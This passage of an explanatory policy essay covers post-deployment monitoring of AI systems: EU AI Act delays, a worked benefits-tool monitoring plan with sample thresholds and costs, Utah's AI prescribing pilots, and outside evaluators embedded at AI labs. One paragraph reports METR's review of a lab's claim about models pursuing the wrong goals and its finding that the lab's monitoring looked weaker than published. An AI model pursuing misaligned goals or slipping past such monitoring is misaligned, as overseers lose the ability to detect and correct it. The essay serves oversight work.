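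Many older systems will stay outside the rules for longer. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A supplier that lawfully sold one copy of a hiring tool before December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards. This exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so a benefits tool launched next year could run for more than three years before it has to comply. Canada's directive has a similar gap for systems from before April 2020, with no end date.

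The EU had a serious reason for the delay. It wanted technical standards ready first so that providers would know how to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

#### What the plan can leave out

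The 2026 regulation also removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission will instead publish a voluntary template three months before the rules for benefits tools start. The EU says this lets providers design monitoring to suit their organisation. That is reasonable, since a hiring tool and a traffic system need very different checks, but it will make the plans harder to compare.

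Article 72 sets no interval for checks, no budget and no level of error that requires a response, and it doesn't require providers to publish what they find. A provider could promise an annual check in its plan and do it late without anyone outside noticing. The consequences could be stronger than in most of the cases so far, because member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act. But a regulator can punish a missed check only if the plan is specific enough to show that the provider missed it.

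### A commitment that outsiders can check

A public body can write a better monitoring commitment before 2027. Suppose a benefits agency buys an AI tool to sort 120,000 claims a year, sending each one either to quick payment or to an officer for fuller checks. All figures in this example are invented. In tests before launch, the tool sorted 5% of claims wrongly. It saves an average of 10 minutes of officer time per claim, worth £5, or £600,000 a year in total.

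| Part of the commitment | Wording for the benefits tool | Failure it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | The head of internal audit, with a named deputy | The project team breaks up after launch |
| Budget | £480,000 over five years, for monitoring only | The project budget closes |
| Trigger | Every 30,000 claims or three months, whichever comes first, and after each new version | The system changes before its review |
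| Threshold | 48 or more wrongly sorted claims in a random sample of 600 | Nobody can agree on what counts as "significant" |
| Response | Officers take over the affected claims until a new sample passes | The agency files the result and does nothing |
| Publication | Results online within 30 days, good or bad | The results stay inside the agency |
| Consequence | Approval lapses if a result is three months late | The agency has nothing to lose |

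The owner has to be a person with time and authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. It recommends evidence including a named reviewer, a trigger for intervening and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models similarly asks companies to assign responsibility for risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code separates owning a risk from overseeing it and providing assurance, and asks companies to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

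#### How the check works

Each quarter, officers decide 600 randomly chosen claims from scratch, without seeing where the tool sent them. The owner compares the two sets of decisions and counts the claims the tool sorted wrongly.

The threshold of 48 errors is 8% of the sample. If the tool's true error rate is still 5%, a sample will reach 48 errors by chance only about once in 1,000 checks. If the rate has doubled to 10%, a single check will detect the problem about 96% of the time. If the rate has risen to 8%, a single check has about an even chance of detecting it, but at least one of four checks over a year would do so about 95% of the time.

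Small groups need larger samples, so once a year officers re-decide 400 extra claims from each of three small groups. The threshold is 32 errors, again 8%, and the check would catch a doubling of a group's error rate about nine times in ten.

Officers can be wrong too, and they may share the tool's biases. An outside reviewer repeats one in ten of their decisions, a method that worked well with Gujarat's pollution auditors. A year later, the owner checks which of the sampled decisions claimants overturned on appeal. This check comes too late to stop an early problem, but it may reveal errors that both the tool and the officers made.

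| Yearly work | Amount | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four quarterly samples | 2,400 claims at 30 minutes each | £36,000 |
| Extra samples after two new versions | 1,200 claims | £18,000 |
| Extra samples for three small groups | 1,200 claims | £18,000 |
| Outside review of one decision in ten | 480 claims at £25 each | £12,000 |
| Analysis and a public report | 30 days at £400 | £12,000 |
| Total | | £96,000 |

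That comes to 80p a claim, or 16% of what the tool saves. If a recession doubled the number of claims, the usage trigger would double the number of regular checks. The agency could allow for this by setting the budget at 80p a claim instead of a fixed sum.

The agency's contract with its supplier should require notice before each new version and let the agency keep the old version until the new one has passed. Otherwise the supplier could update the tool without the agency knowing which version it was sampling. In return, the agency should send the supplier its error counts, which the supplier would need for its own monitoring under Article 72.

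#### Making the consequence believable

Threatening to let a tool's approval lapse won't change much if officials can't realistically do it, as the late trials of American medicines suggest. If the benefits tool stopped, officers would need another 20,000 hours a year, about 12 full-time jobs. A minister would be unlikely to let the approval lapse if families then had to wait months for money.

The appraisal should therefore state where those 12 officers would come from. If the agency can't find them, it should choose a smaller consequence that it would actually impose. For example, it could stop using the tool for one type of claim for each month that a result is late. The agency would feel the loss immediately, but claimants would hardly notice.

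### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is already testing a usage-based trigger. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state can relax its rules for a particular AI product for a "limited, supervised period" if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. The office describes these agreements as 12-month tests to gather data before the state makes policy, not as endorsements.

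One of the companies taking part, Nolla Health, has an app that prescribes acne treatments for the skin to adults. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reported the state's authorisation in October. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the stages:

- for the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it
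- in a stage covering 500 patients, the app prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the prescriptions daily
- after that, a physician reviews a sample every week

The pilot ends on 5 October 2027, and the company needs the state to act again if it wants to continue. This gives the company an incentive to carry out the monitoring. The early stages of checking are also hard to skip because they are part of the service, not a separate study that somebody has to start.

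The stages are only as good as the physicians' ability to detect mistakes. A tool that makes a serious mistake with 3% of patients has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 patients without one. After 600 patients without a serious mistake, the state could be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 0.5%. That may be good enough for acne creams, which is presumably why the state started with them, but not for a drug that can kill.

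ASCO AI in Oncology's account defines the stages by patient numbers and gives no rate of disagreement that would stop the app from advancing to the next stage. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but that figure doesn't show how serious the disagreements were, and a physician who sees the recommendation first may be inclined to accept it. The reviews look at prescriptions, so finding out whether patients' skin improved, or who stopped the treatment because of a rash, would require following up with the patients.

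The company's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, which also raises a concern about independence. Nobody has shown that this affects the reviews, but the pilot would be more convincing if the state drew a random sample of cases and paid a dermatologist with no ties to the company to review them again.

Doctronic's earlier Utah pilot, for renewing existing prescriptions, uses a similar design. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the American law firm Dinsmore. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that the state had not consulted the board. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board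 Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026).

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". They do, but that isn't necessarily a fault. Reviewing every case forever would remove most of the reason for using the AI, and a random 10% of a busy service's cases can give a better estimate of its error rate than the first 250 cases did. It matters more whether the sampling continues after public attention has moved on, and whether full review resumes when the company changes its model. Nolla worked with the state's medical board before its launch.

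Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, says a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so the Food and Drug Administration might still consider the app a medical device that needs its permission.

### Monitoring by governments and outside evaluators

In the benefits example, the agency monitors one tool in its own offices. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should connect information from many organisations. This would cover where companies have built a model into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. They point to other industries where companies already share such information and suggest specific data that governments could collect.

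The split between provider and deployer is a strong argument for a government role. Suppose 30 councils use tools built on the same model, and each sees two odd refusals a month. No council would think much of two cases, but a regulator that saw all 60 might notice that they involve the same kind of claimant. Governments can also compel companies to share data they would otherwise keep from competitors.

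Even if a government collected monitoring data centrally, it would need people who understand the data, and New York City's consumer department lacked them. Governments also promote many AI systems themselves, and a promoter that ran the data collection would still want to avoid bad news. A central monitoring body should therefore not report to the ministers who launched the systems.

Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies is a newer arrangement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to examiners based inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

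A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from pursuing the wrong goals. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't judge those examples for themselves.

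That is still much better than knowing nothing, and some secrecy is sensible, since details of a weakness can help people exploit it. A good compromise would be to publish the number of redactions, who asked for them and the general reason for each. Both companies also chose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories once did. METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that a chosen evaluator can be blunt, but we can't tell from one report how evaluators will behave when their access depends on the company's goodwill. These arrangements also concern what happens inside the developer, so they would not reveal whether a benefits office is misusing a tool built on the developer's model.

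### Three objections

#### Cost

The benefits agency can easily afford £96,000 a year, because the tool saves £600,000. A small council with 6,000 claims would save only £30,000 with the same tool, but would need samples almost as large to get equally informative results. Even a single yearly sample of 600 claims would cost £9,000, nearly a third of the savings.

Small councils have good reason to object to the cost of monitoring. They could share the work by drawing one sample from all the councils that use the tool, with a few dozen claims from each. That would catch a fault in the tool, though it would often miss a problem that affects only one council. If even the shared cost is more than the tool saves, the council probably shouldn't buy the tool.

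#### Privacy

Checking for bias often requires sensitive information about people, such as ethnicity or health. The 2026 EU regulation's new Article 4a lets deployers, as well as providers, use such data to find and correct serious biases when no other data would do. They must restrict access, use safeguards such as pseudonyms and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The article doesn't require deployers to do these checks.

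Article 4a also bars organisations from passing the sensitive data to other parties. A benefits office couldn't send claimants' ethnicity to the supplier, so it would have to run the test itself and send only the totals. That protects claimants, but the office needs someone who can run the test, and outside review may be harder.

Apart from its use of sensitive characteristics, the model commitment intrudes little on privacy. Officers re-decide 4% of claims using files they could already see, and the public report contains only totals. The agency can combine groups that are too small to report without identifying people. Monitoring chatbot conversations raises a much harder privacy question, because users may have typed things they would never have told an official.

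#### Slower adoption

If the benefits agency delayed the tool's launch by three months to prepare for monitoring, it would lose about £150,000 in savings, and some claimants would wait longer for their money. It could avoid most of the delay by collecting its baseline from past claims while it negotiates the contract.

Monitoring can also allow an earlier launch. A regulator that trusts the checks after launch can accept less proof beforehand, which is roughly the deal Utah has offered Nolla. Without those checks, a cautious regulator would have to require a long trial first or refuse approval. The objection is stronger against rules that nobody knows how to follow yet, so the EU had a fair case for waiting until its standards were ready.

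### When light monitoring is enough

Article 72 requires monitoring to be proportionate to the risk. A useful test of proportionality is whether any likely monitoring result would change what the organisation does. A tool that suggests keywords for filing internal emails doesn't need random sampling or an outside reviewer, because staff see its mistakes as they happen and can ignore its suggestions, and the mistakes do little harm.

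For a low-risk tool, it should be enough to have an automatic alert for sharp changes in its behaviour, a way for staff to report problems, and a record of who decided that this was enough and why. The record matters because uses change. A tool that transcribes team meetings may be harmless, but if social workers start using it to record visits to children, a missing "not" could affect where a child lives. The organisation should review its decision whenever the tool gets a new kind of user or starts to influence a decision about a person.

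Heavy monitoring can also become lighter with time. If the benefits tool passed eight quarterly checks in a row, the agency could reasonably move to two a year and halve the cost of its regular samples. It should set this rule before launch, so that nobody can relax the checks just after a bad result, and return to quarterly checks after a major new version.
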